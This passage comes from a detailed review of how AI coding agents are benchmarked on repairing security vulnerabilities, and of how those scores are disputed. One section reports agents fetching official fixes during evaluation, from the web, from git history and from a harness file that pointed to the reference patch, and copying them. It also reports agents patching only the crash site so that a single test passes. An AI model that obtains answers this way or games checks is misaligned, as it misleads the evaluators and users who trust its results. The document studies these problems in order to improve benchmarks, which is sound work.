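The patch from the start of the report would no longer apply, because its context lines are gone and `len` doesn't exist. A model that remembered the old patch would have to adapt it. But the idea behind the fix, comparing the length with the size of the array, still works. Rewriting therefore prevents exact copying, but a model may still benefit from remembering what was wrong.

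On the finished *PatchBench* tasks, the share of patches above the DiffBLEU threshold fell to 0% for Codex, 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.4% for Claude Code. The drop doesn't show how much of the earlier 25% came from memory, because the tasks also changed in other ways. *PatchBench* keeps only flaws whose fix lies outside the crash stack, which makes the right place harder to find. About 40% of the patches scored exactly zero because they changed entirely different code from the reference patch. A patch in the wrong place won't resemble the developers' fix even if the model remembers that fix. The comparison also appears to use the rewritten reference patches, in which case even a faithful copy of the old fix could score low.

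The method is still useful without that proof because it removes the simplest way to get a correct patch from memory. Models will probably train on the current tasks, which are public, but researchers can then apply the method again.

### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can find a fix during the test instead of remembering it. Le and colleagues describe three ways Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, some of them in setups they deliberately recreated.

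**Web search.** Claude Code can search and fetch web pages by default. In one task, from a Go package for compressed files, the agent's first four actions were web requests, and the fourth retrieved the official fix. The agent then made the same change and cited the page as its source. The patch passed both the PoC and the developer's test. Search engines index security advisories within hours, so an agent can find the fix for almost any CVE in a benchmark with a single query.

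The harness has to block network access as well as turn off the search tool, because an agent with a terminal can still download a page or fetch newer commits. Even a network block can fail. Zhang and colleagues blocked everything except requests to the model, but the model provider's own web search still worked. One configuration solved 64 tasks with this search available and 58 after the researchers disabled it.

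According to the bug description in a task from an HTML sanitizer written in Go, an earlier bug had come back. The agent searched the project's Git history for that bug, found the commit that had fixed it, and copied the fix almost line for line. Le and colleagues now replace the history with a single commit containing the vulnerable code.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with the same bug report would have done what the agent did. Deleting commits made after the vulnerable version is clearly right, since a maintainer facing a new flaw couldn't have them. Deleting older commits too prevents more leaks but removes information that maintainers normally use. Zhang and colleagues delete only the later commits, which is closer to real work but probably wouldn't have prevented this case.

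An early version of the harness kept build scripts and the official fix in the same directory and gave the agent full access to it, with instructions to look there for information about the task. In a PHP task, the agent opened a configuration file that gave the location of the official fix and then produced a textually identical patch. The harness now copies only the permitted files to a separate place before the agent starts.

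These agents used tools and files provided in the test setup and didn't have to break into anything. Properly separating files and networks would therefore probably have prevented more cheating than an instruction against it.

### Faults that fail good work

In some runs, each command took about two minutes when the agent ran it but a fraction of a second when the researchers ran it by hand. The agent's own records didn't show the cause. Before every terminal command, Claude Code sent a request to a second, smaller model to check that the command was safe. The researchers' network had no route to that model, so each request failed after about 120 seconds, and the command then ran anyway.

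Fifteen commands would use up the harness's usual 30-minute limit. This affects large projects most because the agent has to run more commands to explore and test them, so readers would wrongly conclude from the results that the model can't handle large projects. Le and colleagues found the cause only by reading the log of all requests to models, and fixed it with one setting.

A fault of this kind might also have caused DeepSeek-R1's many timeouts in Claude Code on PatchEval, but this is only a guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in the same agent, so any such fault can't have affected both models equally.

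Another fault could make the harness mark a correct repair as failed if the agent had also edited a test. In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, the agent repaired the flaw correctly and then updated an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test in their fix. `git apply` rejected their test changes because the file no longer matched, and the harness recorded a failed repair without running the maintainers' test. The harness now restores the original test files before it adds the new tests.

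According to Le and colleagues, the five problems can each affect between about 5% (the readable files) and about 32% (the clashing tests) of cases in a full run, or roughly 6 to 36 of 112 bugs. Not every affected case gets the wrong verdict, but even 5% is enough to reorder models that score within a few points of each other.

Leaks raise scores and harness faults lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. An agent that frequently searches the web gains from leaked answers, while one that writes many tests loses points when those tests clash with the harness. The errors can also spread to later models if developers train them on successful runs. Those models would learn to look up fixes and might learn not to write tests.

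### Which benchmarks guard against these problems

Le and colleagues checked 13 benchmarks and datasets for nine pitfalls, including the ones above. Five are used with agents: SWE-bench, its multilingual version MultiSWE-bench, SEC-bench, PatchAgent and Agentless. Agentless is a repair system that runs on SWE-bench's tasks, so it is not really a separate benchmark. Another five come from research on older repair tools: ARVO, Vul4J, ExtractFix, the C set Vul4C and the Java set VJBench. The last three, Big-Vul, CVEfixes and VADER, are collections of vulnerabilities with no way to run the programs.

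| Pitfall | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | No benchmark measured their effect on scores |
| Web access | No benchmark blocked it at the network level |
| Access to files | No benchmark had complete restrictions |
| Time limits and hidden behaviour | Only SWE-bench and PatchAgent document time limits; none monitors hidden requests to other models |
| Clashing test files | SWE-bench and MultiSWE-bench don't handle conflicts |
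| Weak checks of the patch | SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix rely on a single PoC |
| Form of the PoC | No benchmark controlled it |
| Git history | Six keep all of it, including SEC-bench and ARVO |
| Narrow choice of languages | Every security benchmark that can run programs covers only C/C++ or only Java |

None of the five benchmarks used with agents addresses all nine pitfalls. PatchAgent comes closest because it gives the model three fixed tools instead of a terminal, though one of those tools reads from a copy of the project that includes its git history. SWE-bench cleans the git history thoroughly for its Python tasks but lets whoever runs the test decide whether to allow network access.

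The older repair sets were designed for tools that couldn't read the git history, so there was no reason to hide it. Leaving it visible becomes a problem only when someone gives the same files to an agent. The survey also omits several newer benchmarks, some of which do better. For example, Zhang and colleagues restrict the network and remove later commits, and *PatchBench* disables web search and checks patches with many inputs.

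Le and colleagues end with five things that every report of a benchmark score should include:

- the exact prompt, with any instructions specific to a case
- the tools the agent had, and how much of the network it could reach
- where the source code came from and how the researchers cleaned it
- which tests decided whether a patch counted as a success
- an analysis of the failures by type, with harness errors kept apart from bad patches

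A benchmark could meet all five points and still have serious leaks, but readers could at least see them. The list omits two important details, the disclosure date of each vulnerability and the training cutoff of each model. Without them, a reader can't tell which fixes a model might have seen in training.

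## How models score and how the scores are disputed

Published repair scores range from 23% to 97%, and differences between models explain only part of that range. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench but 59.2% of those in *PatchBench*, which has harder vulnerabilities and a stricter check.

Several companies and security groups have published scores too. The newest come from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a leaderboard of 48 entries that tests models on writing PoCs and patches. The Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench Results* covers three agents that tried to patch 304 flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares ten agent setups on crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password-manager company 1Password, studies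 six difficult flaws. Other security researchers have sharply criticised the study.

| Date | Test | Model | What the model was told | Check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2026 | CyberBench, Vals AI | Wonder | PoC and crash report (patch tasks) | PoC, plus hidden inputs compared with the maintainers' fix | 80.4%, including PoC-writing tasks |
| 2026 | CWE-bench, 250 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | Threat model | Exploit and functionality tests | 67.1% |
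| Sept 2026 | *PatchBench* | GPT-5.6 Sol | PoC and crash report | Many crashing inputs, output comparison, unit tests | 59.2% |
| Sept 2026 | SEC-bench, 300 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | PoC, crash report and validation commands | The same PoC | 97.3% |
| 2026 | PatchEval-Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | CVE description | Revised security tests, functionality tests | 84% |
| Aug 2026 | FLAWED, 1Password | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged | Guidance that was right, wrong or incomplete | Verdicts of the same two models | 26.0% |
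| May 2026 | Gatti Pinheiro's *CVE-Bench* | GPT-5.5 | Advisory or a shorter hint | Hidden security test, regression tests | 50% |
| 2026 | CRSBench, OpenSSF | GPT-5.4 | For two thirds of the flaws, the commit that introduced them | Several PoCs, functionality tests | 87.3% |
| Feb 2026 | 63 competition crashes, Team Atlanta | Best of ten setups | PoC, crash log and feedback | Automatic checks, then human review | About 71% |
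| 2025 | PatchEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vulnerable function, CVE description, example fix | PoC and functionality tests | 23.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3%, 84% and 59.2% on three benchmarks. In SEC-bench, the agent had both the PoC used for scoring and the commands to run it, so it could keep working until the crash stopped. The other two benchmarks apply further tests.

### The newest models

The current version of CyberBench, dated 5 November 2026, has 60 tasks in which the agent must write a PoC and 56 in which it must write a patch. All come from OSS-Fuzz bugs, mostly memory errors. For patch tasks, the agent gets the vulnerable code, the PoC and the sanitizer report. The harness compiles the edited program, reruns the PoC and compares the program's behaviour with that of the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent has not seen.

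A model listed as Wonder leads with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. These scores combine the two kinds of task and are consistent with a simple average of the two success rates. If so, one extra successful patch would raise the overall score by 0.9 points, and the gap between first and third place would be about three patches.

Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so a low score on this leaderboard doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at repairing vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary form and 74.6% under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for approved security work. Safeguards probably account for most of that gap.

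GPT-6 Astra came 45th with 41.1%. A model that repaired 46 of the 56 programs and wrote no PoCs would get this score. Other combinations also fit, such as 32 patches and 15 PoCs. But Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 43.75%, which is exactly half of 49/56, so it looks likely that several models failed or refused every PoC task. If so, some models near the bottom repair code about as well as those at the top.

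Some superficial patches fail on the hidden inputs. For a memory error in the XML library libxml2, DeepSeek V4 Flash patched the file where the symptom appeared and failed, while GPT-5.5 fixed the underlying problem in another file and passed. In the smart-card library OpenSC, however, three models passed with short patches to one file, although the maintainers' broader fix was in two others. Vals AI concludes that a local patch can pass if it blocks the path to the crash.

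Scores are lower when the model also has to find the flaw. Collinear AI (2026) launched CWE-bench in September with 100 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 led with 47%. Every model failed the same 18 tasks. In one task, three of four leading agents fixed the publicly documented ways to bypass a check on revoked login tokens but missed another that the benchmark's designers had added. They got no credit because an attacker could still exploit the flaw. The 67.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a set of 250 tasks, apparently a later version of the same benchmark, so the 20-point difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

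### Small patches and large ones

The best system in the original PatchEval study, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 53 of 230 flaws (23.0%) when given the vulnerable function. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 84% on the revised tests.

Wei and colleagues also examined how success varied with the size of the reference patch. The next table shows the average number of repairs across all 13 setups (ten models on their own and three agents) and the number SWE-agent made.

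| Lines changed in the reference patch | Flaws | Average repairs | Average rate | Repairs by SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 59 | 19.2 | 32.5% | 23 |
| 5–10 | 44 | 10.4 | 23.6% | 13 |
| 10–20 | 62 | 8.3 | 13.4% | 11 |
| 20–50 | 46 | 4.6 | 10.0% | 6 |
| More than 50 | 19 | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0 |

For the last two groups combined, the average rate above 20 lines was 7.7%. SWE-agent did a little better than average, but its rate also fell, from 39% on the smallest patches to 9% above 20 lines. No setup repaired any of the seven flaws whose fix touched three or more files.

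The size of the reference patch is only a rough guide to difficulty. A large patch gives a model more chances to make a mistake and often means that the same unsafe pattern occurs in several places, but even a fifty-line fix can consist of one simple check repeated. A model can also need a long search to find where a one-line fix belongs.

Success falls much less with patch size in CRSBench than in PatchEval. OpenSSF grouped 2,736 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro according to how many lines the reference patch changed. The success rate was 85.0% for at most two lines, 89.7% for three to six, 92.1% for seven to thirteen, and 75.1% for fourteen or more. The two benchmarks differ in their vulnerabilities, tests and tools, so newer models may explain only part of the gap in results. Still, the success rate on the largest patches shows that the near-total failure in PatchEval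 was not a fixed limit on language models.

Overall, the three CRSBench agents scored 86.3%, 86.6% and 87.3%. The best and worst were only nine attempts apart out of 912 each.

The models' success rates were a few points higher on flaws where they received the commit that introduced the bug. Judging by the counts, 206 flaws came with that commit and 98 other flaws did not, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the two sets of flaws.

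In a separate CRSBench experiment, agents tried to find and then fix 51 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, with up to three trials for each. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 and fixed 42 of those (89%), while Gemini 3 Flash found 31 and fixed 29 (94%). Out of all 51 flaws, Claude fixed 82% and Gemini 57%. Gemini's higher success rate on the flaws it found doesn't show that it is better at repair, because those flaws were probably the easier ones.

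### Patches that people have read

Together, PatchEval's 13 setups repaired 98 of the 230 flaws, nearly twice as many as the best setup alone. Only five flaws were repaired by all 13 setups, and 15 were repaired by exactly one. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models complement each other. But 13 attempts would repair more flaws than one even if all the models had identical skills, so luck probably explains part of the gain.

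Team Atlanta tested whether such variety is useful in practice. Its members at Georgia Tech ran ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 crashes in 24 C and Java projects. The flaws were synthetic ones from the AI Cyber Challenge, not CVEs. Each agent received the PoC and the crash log and had up to three attempts. After each failure, it saw the output of the checks that decided the automatic result.

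The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand, and a second person cross-checked 456 of them. The best setups repaired about 45 of the 63 crashes correctly, and the weakest about 36. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repaired 33 of the same crashes.

In the best setups, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, compared with about 40% in the weakest. Based on these rounded figures, roughly 56 patches passed the checks in a leading setup and 60 in the weakest, so the automatic checks alone might have ranked the weakest setup higher.

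There were 145 of these wrong patches, and Team Atlanta sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per patch:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added too weak a check | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong security strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

In a task based on the network analyser Wireshark, many agents sized a memory operation using a length from the incoming packet, which an attacker controls. The code looked reasonable and passed every test, but it relied on the same value that caused the flaw.

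The researchers also gave passing patches from several agents to GPT-5.3 Codex and asked it to choose the best. They told it only that all the patches had passed the tests. The patches it chose matched or beat those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. Comparing patches seems to make a poor one easier to spot, but it can't help when every candidate is wrong.

### The 1Password study

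On 6 August 2026, 1Password published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The study uses six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. To qualify, a vulnerability also needed an official fix that made substantial changes across several files, functions or code paths.

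GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, because developers sometimes get these wrong. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

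The remaining 6,080 patches fell into three broad groups:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% fixed it but altered other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the program vulnerable, added a new vulnerability, or both.

With correct guidance, the share of complete fixes rose to 31%. With wrong guidance, it fell to 15%.

The security company Trail of Bits responded on 15 September with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, its main objections were that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. After excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked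 the supplied exploit.

The two percentages measure different things. A patch to the caption library would count towards the 86% but not the 26.0% if it rejected the 200-byte caption in the PoC but let a 100-byte one overflow the array, or if it rejected every caption. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits itself says that 86% is far too generous as a measure of repair. The starting groups also differ, because the 3,067 patches are only about half of those in the study.

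Trail of Bits is right that the average depends on the mix of prompts. More prompts with wrong guidance would have lowered 1Password's 26.0%. But the mix explains only part of the result, because correct guidance raised the rate by just five points. The restrictions on testing may matter more. Feedback more than doubled the average number of repairs in PatchEval, and the 31% apparently still includes single attempts, so it is a poor estimate of what a well-equipped agent could do with the same flaws.

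### Errors in the grading

Another criticism concerns how 1Password graded patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the two grades. The hostile blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) quotes the paper as saying that the automatic grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time.

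The post also describes an off-by-one bug in the kernel maintainers' first fix for the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail. The maintainers corrected the bug in the next commit, but the graders had only the first fix as a reference, so they identified the bug in just 24 of the 248 patches that reproduced it. If they counted the other 224 as complete fixes, removing those would lower the overall rate from 26.0% to about 22%.

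For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches with the right general design moved the memory error elsewhere instead of removing it. The graders also accepted many of these.

These errors made the models look better than they were, while the restrictions that Trail of Bits criticised probably made them look worse. Nobody has measured either effect across all six vulnerabilities, so the two may not cancel out. flyingpenguin calls the study disinformation, which goes well beyond the evidence. The paper reported the grading problems, though its headline figures did not reflect them.

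The published success rates with correct guidance also differ: the post gives 65.0%, while 1Password's revised account gives 31%. The difference is unexplained, but the two figures may cover different outcomes or different sets of prompts. Both sources give a success rate of about 15% with wrong guidance.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project to fix open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticises two of that project's patches. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) says that Trail of Bits was the most recent former employer of all three 1Password authors. Hussain, who also used to work there, faults the 1Password paper for overlooking obvious earlier work such as AutoPatchBench and for describing comments from three industry colleagues as peer review. Those are fair criticisms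 of the scholarship, but they don't show whether 26.0% is too high or too low.

1Password revised the study on 26 October without changing the headline figure. It says the first phase modelled limits that developers might plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken guidance. It acknowledges that these limits may have made the agents perform worse, and says stronger verification should be tested next. All 6,480 patches are public, so others can regrade them.

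### How precise the scores are

Even a perfectly graded score is uncertain, because a benchmark contains only a sample of vulnerabilities. For PatchEval's best result, the success rate is p = 53/230 = 0.230, and its standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.230 × 0.770 ÷ 230) ≈ 0.028.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 5.4 percentage points, in each direction. Wilson's method, which is slightly more accurate for proportions, gives 18% to 29%. This interval is a range of plausible success rates on a larger collection of similar flaws. It doesn't account for bad tests, or for the 230 runnable cases not being a random sample of CVEs.

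The same formula would give 1Password's result a misleadingly small margin of 1.1 points, because it treats all 6,080 cases as independent. A thousand patches for the Chrome flaw mostly show how models handle that one flaw, so for a claim about complex vulnerabilities in general, the sample size is closer to six.

For example, if the success rates for the six vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average would be 20 ÷ √6, or about 8 points. (The 20 is invented, but 1Password does say that the rates varied considerably.) With only six values, a 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors, or 21 points, on either side of the average, so the interval around 26% would run from 5% to 47%. More patches for the same six flaws would barely narrow it. The researchers also picked the flaws for their difficulty, so even a narrow interval would not estimate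 the success rate on ordinary CVEs.

Smaller tests have wide margins of error too. Team Atlanta's best result, 45 out of 63, has an interval of 59% to 81%, and the 2025 result of 33 has an interval of 40% to 64%. Both systems faced the same crashes, so comparing them crash by crash would be more precise than comparing the two intervals. But Team Atlanta ran each of ten setups once and then singled out the best, which tends to exaggerate the gain. On the 56 patch tasks in CyberBench, a model with a true success rate of 85% could score nine percentage points higher or lower by chance.

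Missing runs also make models harder to compare. BountyBench, from May 2025, has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real systems, all of which earned their finders bounties. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* record covers ten models and 24 items but has results for only 28% of the possible model-item pairs. If one model attempted mostly easy patches and another mostly hard ones, their average scores would be a poor guide to which was better at patching.

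### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Maintainers may also reject a patch that works, for example because its code is hard to maintain or doesn't fit the project. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, asked maintainers to judge AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would not have merged about half of these changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in merge decisions.

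This study tested agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 on ordinary bugs, so the figure may not hold for security patches or current models. The agents also couldn't revise their patches in response to review comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The result still suggests that a solve rate overstates how much finished work a maintainer would receive.

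Reviewing the rejected patches also takes time. The average attempt in the 1Password study cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, each complete fix costs about $8 to $11 in model use, but someone would have to examine about four patches to find it. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex security patch often takes as much understanding as writing one. If they are right, cheap patches save little work on such flaws. In its comments to 1Password, Anthropic recommended checks that run the patched program, with experts making the final decision.

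In Patch the Planet, those experts are Trail of Bits engineers, who sort the model's findings and work on fixes with the maintainers (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). The first week covered 19 projects, including cURL, Python and Go, and more than 30 have now joined. Any patches that maintainers accept will reflect the engineers' work as well as the model's, so the acceptance rate won't be directly comparable with a benchmark score.

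A maintainer's decision also doesn't settle whether a patch is correct. The maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced one Trail of Bits patch with their own fix, and according to flyingpenguin, their fix allowed a client to crash the server. The first fix for Copy Fail was also faulty. Two cases can't establish how often people get such fixes wrong, and the 1Password study didn't measure it. Without a human success rate, it is unclear how far 26% is below what a skilled developer would score.

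## Whether a pass shows understanding of the code

A pass shows that a patch satisfied a benchmark's checks. How much the model had to understand depends on the task, because a pass can draw on several abilities and few benchmarks require all of them. (A model that remembers the published fix may need hardly any.)

| Ability | In the caption library | A design that needs it | A design that doesn't |
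|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a valid patch | Getting the line counts in the hunk header right | VulnRepairEval, where the model writes the diff | *PatchBench*, where the agent edits the files |
| Reading a crash report | Getting from the sanitizer error to `read_caption` | SEC-bench | VLoc Bench, which has no crash report |
| Recognising a familiar flaw | Noticing a copy into a fixed array with no length check | VLoc Bench | SEC-bench, where the crash report names the error |
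| Tracing a cause across files | Finding the code that read `len` from the image | *PatchBench* | PatchEval, when the prompt includes the vulnerable function |
| Knowing the intended behaviour | Returning an error for a long caption instead of cutting it short | Benchmarks that use developer's tests | SEC-bench, which checks only the PoC |

A model can pass many SEC-bench tasks by reading the crash report and adding a competent check at the location it gives. GPT-5.6 Sol may have much deeper skill than that, but its 97.3% score on SEC-bench doesn't require it. VLoc Bench, by Priyanshu and colleagues, instead requires the model to search the repository and recognise the flaw, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model could write the fix.

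Intended behaviour is often the hardest thing to work out from the code, especially for flaws that never cause a crash. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security flaws, describes agents that hardened the visible operation but left the unsafe decision in a helper function. Others corrected the program's input handling but not its authorisation check. An agent's own tests can miss such an omission if another check happens to reject the test request.

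### A crash in mruby's virtual machine and a wrong number in its compiler

CVE-2022-1276, one of the SEC-bench tasks, is an out-of-bounds read in mruby, a small implementation of Ruby. mruby compiles a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a virtual machine runs. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments to a method. For a call with up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a storage slot in the virtual machine. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register.

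The PoC triggers the flaw by assigning to part of a string, which Ruby handles as a method call. The keyword argument and the assigned value add two to the argument count, so 13 ordinary arguments bring the total to 15, and the compiler should pack them into an array. The compiler correctly sets the limit to 13, but a later check compares against 14, so the arguments stay unpacked. Because the total is 15, the virtual machine handles the arguments as if they were packed. It treats an ordinary value as the array's address, reads memory it shouldn't, and crashes.

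The maintainers corrected the condition in the compiler. *PatchBench* examines an agent's patch that leaves the compiler unchanged and instead checks that the value is an array at the point in the virtual machine where the crash occurred. The PoC then runs without crashing, which is all that SEC-bench requires.

The agent's patch leaves two problems. It protects only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. Also, if the first argument is a real array, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list. The program then continues with the wrong values and gives no sign of an error.

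The compiler had finished before the crash, so none of its functions appear in the crash stack. To find the cause, an agent has to work out why the virtual machine expected an array and then find the code that should have created one.

### How often agents patch the crash site

On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place, since the developers' own fix was on the stack in 208 of the 300 tasks. But *PatchBench* reports that in the other 92 tasks, 64% of Codex's patches (about 59) still changed a function on the stack and passed the PoC.

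These figures also imply that Codex changed a function on the crash stack in nearly 90% of the 208 tasks where the developers had done so. It made its changes outside the stack more often when the proper fix was there, so it wasn't simply editing whatever the report named.

The 64% may include good patches, since a patch can change a function on the stack as well as the true cause, and some flaws have more than one sound fix. *PatchBench* doesn't report how many of the 59 patches left the flaw in place. The figure does show that a PoC check gives an agent little reason to look further once the crash has stopped.

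A benchmark can reveal this by scoring location separately. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests agents on Linux kernel crashes, reruns each crash 25 times to see whether the patch stops it. To score location, it divides the number of functions that both the agent and the developers changed by the number that either changed. The mruby patch would pass the crash test but score zero on location. Like other patch-site scores, though, this one also gives zero to a sound fix in a different function.

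### Selecting flaws fixed away from the crash

To select flaws that the developers fixed outside the crash stack, the researchers behind *PatchBench* run the PoC and record two lists of active functions, one when the program first reaches the code that the developers changed and one when it crashes. If F_p is the first set of functions and F_c the second, their overlap is

ρ = |F_p ∩ F_c| ÷ |F_p ∪ F_c|,

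the number of functions in both sets divided by the number in either. A flaw qualifies if the developers' fix is off the crash stack and ρ is at most 1/2.

Suppose that `main` in the caption library calls `load_image`, which first calls `read_header` to read and store the caption's length and then calls `read_caption`, where the program crashes. If the fix is in `read_header`, the first set is `main`, `load_image` and `read_header`, and the second is `main`, `load_image` and `read_caption`. The sets have two functions in common out of four in total, so ρ is 0.5 and the flaw just qualifies. If `load_image` read the length itself, the fix would be in a function that was still active during the crash, and the flaw would not qualify.

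This rule makes the crash report much less useful for finding the fix. An agent can still start from the crash, but it has to trace the bad value back to a function that has already returned.

### Four ways in which patches fail

The researchers examined patches that compiled and stopped the original PoC but failed a later check. They describe four patterns, some of which can occur together.

| What the patch does | Example | Published count |
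|---|---|---|
| Guards the symptom with an incomplete local check | In the chemistry toolkit RDKit, Codex enlarged one list just before it overflowed, but the same bad values could still reach other arrays | 41 of 81 for Codex, 47 of 87 for Claude Code, 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Stops the crash but leaves or creates wrong output | In the 3D-model library Assimp, Claude Code rewrote a loop and changed the number of faces in the result | 15 of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison |
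| Deletes the unsafe operation or the whole feature | In the network library nDPI, Buttercup, an AI Cyber Challenge system, removed the code that extracts metadata from encrypted connections | None |
| Adds too broad a check | The patch blocks the PoC but also rejects valid inputs | 3 of the same 18 Codex patches |

Incomplete local checks account for about half of the failures for all three agents. The other counts cover only a small group of Codex patches, so they don't show how common those patterns are overall. Deleting code may also be the proper fix, for example when a program frees the same block of memory twice and the patch removes the second call.

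The prompt told the agents to find the underlying cause and make sure the patch addressed it, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the failures. The agents could also rerun the PoC, and many probably stopped once it passed. Raising the spending limit per task from $5 to $25 increased Codex's solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain beyond $15. At $25, no more than 1.4% of tasks used up the budget, so the agents mostly stopped on their own. In the main test, all 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

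Automatic checks can miss differences that experts see. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compares Codex with Kumushi, an agent designed to trace crashes to their causes. The two showed no statistically significant difference on three automatic checks, but experts rated Kumushi's patches higher (p = 0.0065). The paper suggests flagging any patch that changes code near the crash without touching a likely cause. This could help human reviewers find patches like the one for mruby, but automatically rejecting every flagged patch would be risky because some guards added at the crash site are correct fixes.

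### Naming a line and explaining it

Localisation raises the same question, because a model can give a plausible location without knowing what is wrong there. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) studied this in a chain of three small models for C and C++ code. The first flags a function as vulnerable, the second writes out the faulty line, and the third explains the flaw.

The second model, CodeT5, generates the line as text instead of choosing one from the file, so the line may not exist there. Even after the researchers standardized the formatting, 90.83% of the generated lines matched no line in the source. They then replaced each generated line with the real line spelled most like it. In the caption library, this would turn `memcpy(caption, data, length);` into the line with the faulty copy, but `return store_caption(caption, size);` into a line with nothing wrong with it.

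The top-ranked line was correct in 83.79% of cases with this matching and 83.06% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.76 to 2.31 percentage points, so requiring the line to exist did not measurably improve accuracy.

The paper reports that exact matching found the right line in 41.60% of functions, but it could have done so in at most 9.17% if the model had generated one line per function. The 90.83% may therefore count many candidates per function. Le and Huynh no longer have the individual outputs needed to check this.

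The third model also explained vulnerabilities poorly when given the right line. Two people rated its explanations of 50 vulnerable functions from 1 to 5. The average rating for the root cause was 1.34 when the model was given the function with the predicted line, and 1.86 when it was given the function with the true line and type of weakness. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even with the true line, 87% of explanations contained an unsupported claim. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

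The detectors in the same study did no better than chance at telling a vulnerable function from its patched version. Most models in VLoc Bench also behaved similarly on vulnerable and patched code. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to detect flaws, but not trained on written reasoning, scored well when the safe examples were unrelated code but raised many false alarms on patched versions. These models had apparently learned more about how vulnerable code tends to look than about what makes it vulnerable.

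Larger models also reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on faulty reasoning. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless `sprintf` call. It praised the actual flaw, a `strncpy` call that read past the end of a buffer, as good practice.

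A repair test would probably catch the mistake of blaming the `sprintf` call, since patching that call would leave the proof of concept (PoC) working. This is an advantage over yes-or-no detection, which doesn't penalize a wrong explanation. However, a check at the crash site can stop a PoC even when the agent hasn't found the cause, which is why the mruby patch passed.

### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

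Researchers can also test understanding by rewriting a program so that it looks different but does the same thing. A model that follows what the code does should handle both versions about equally well, while one that depends on familiar names and layouts should do worse on the rewritten version.

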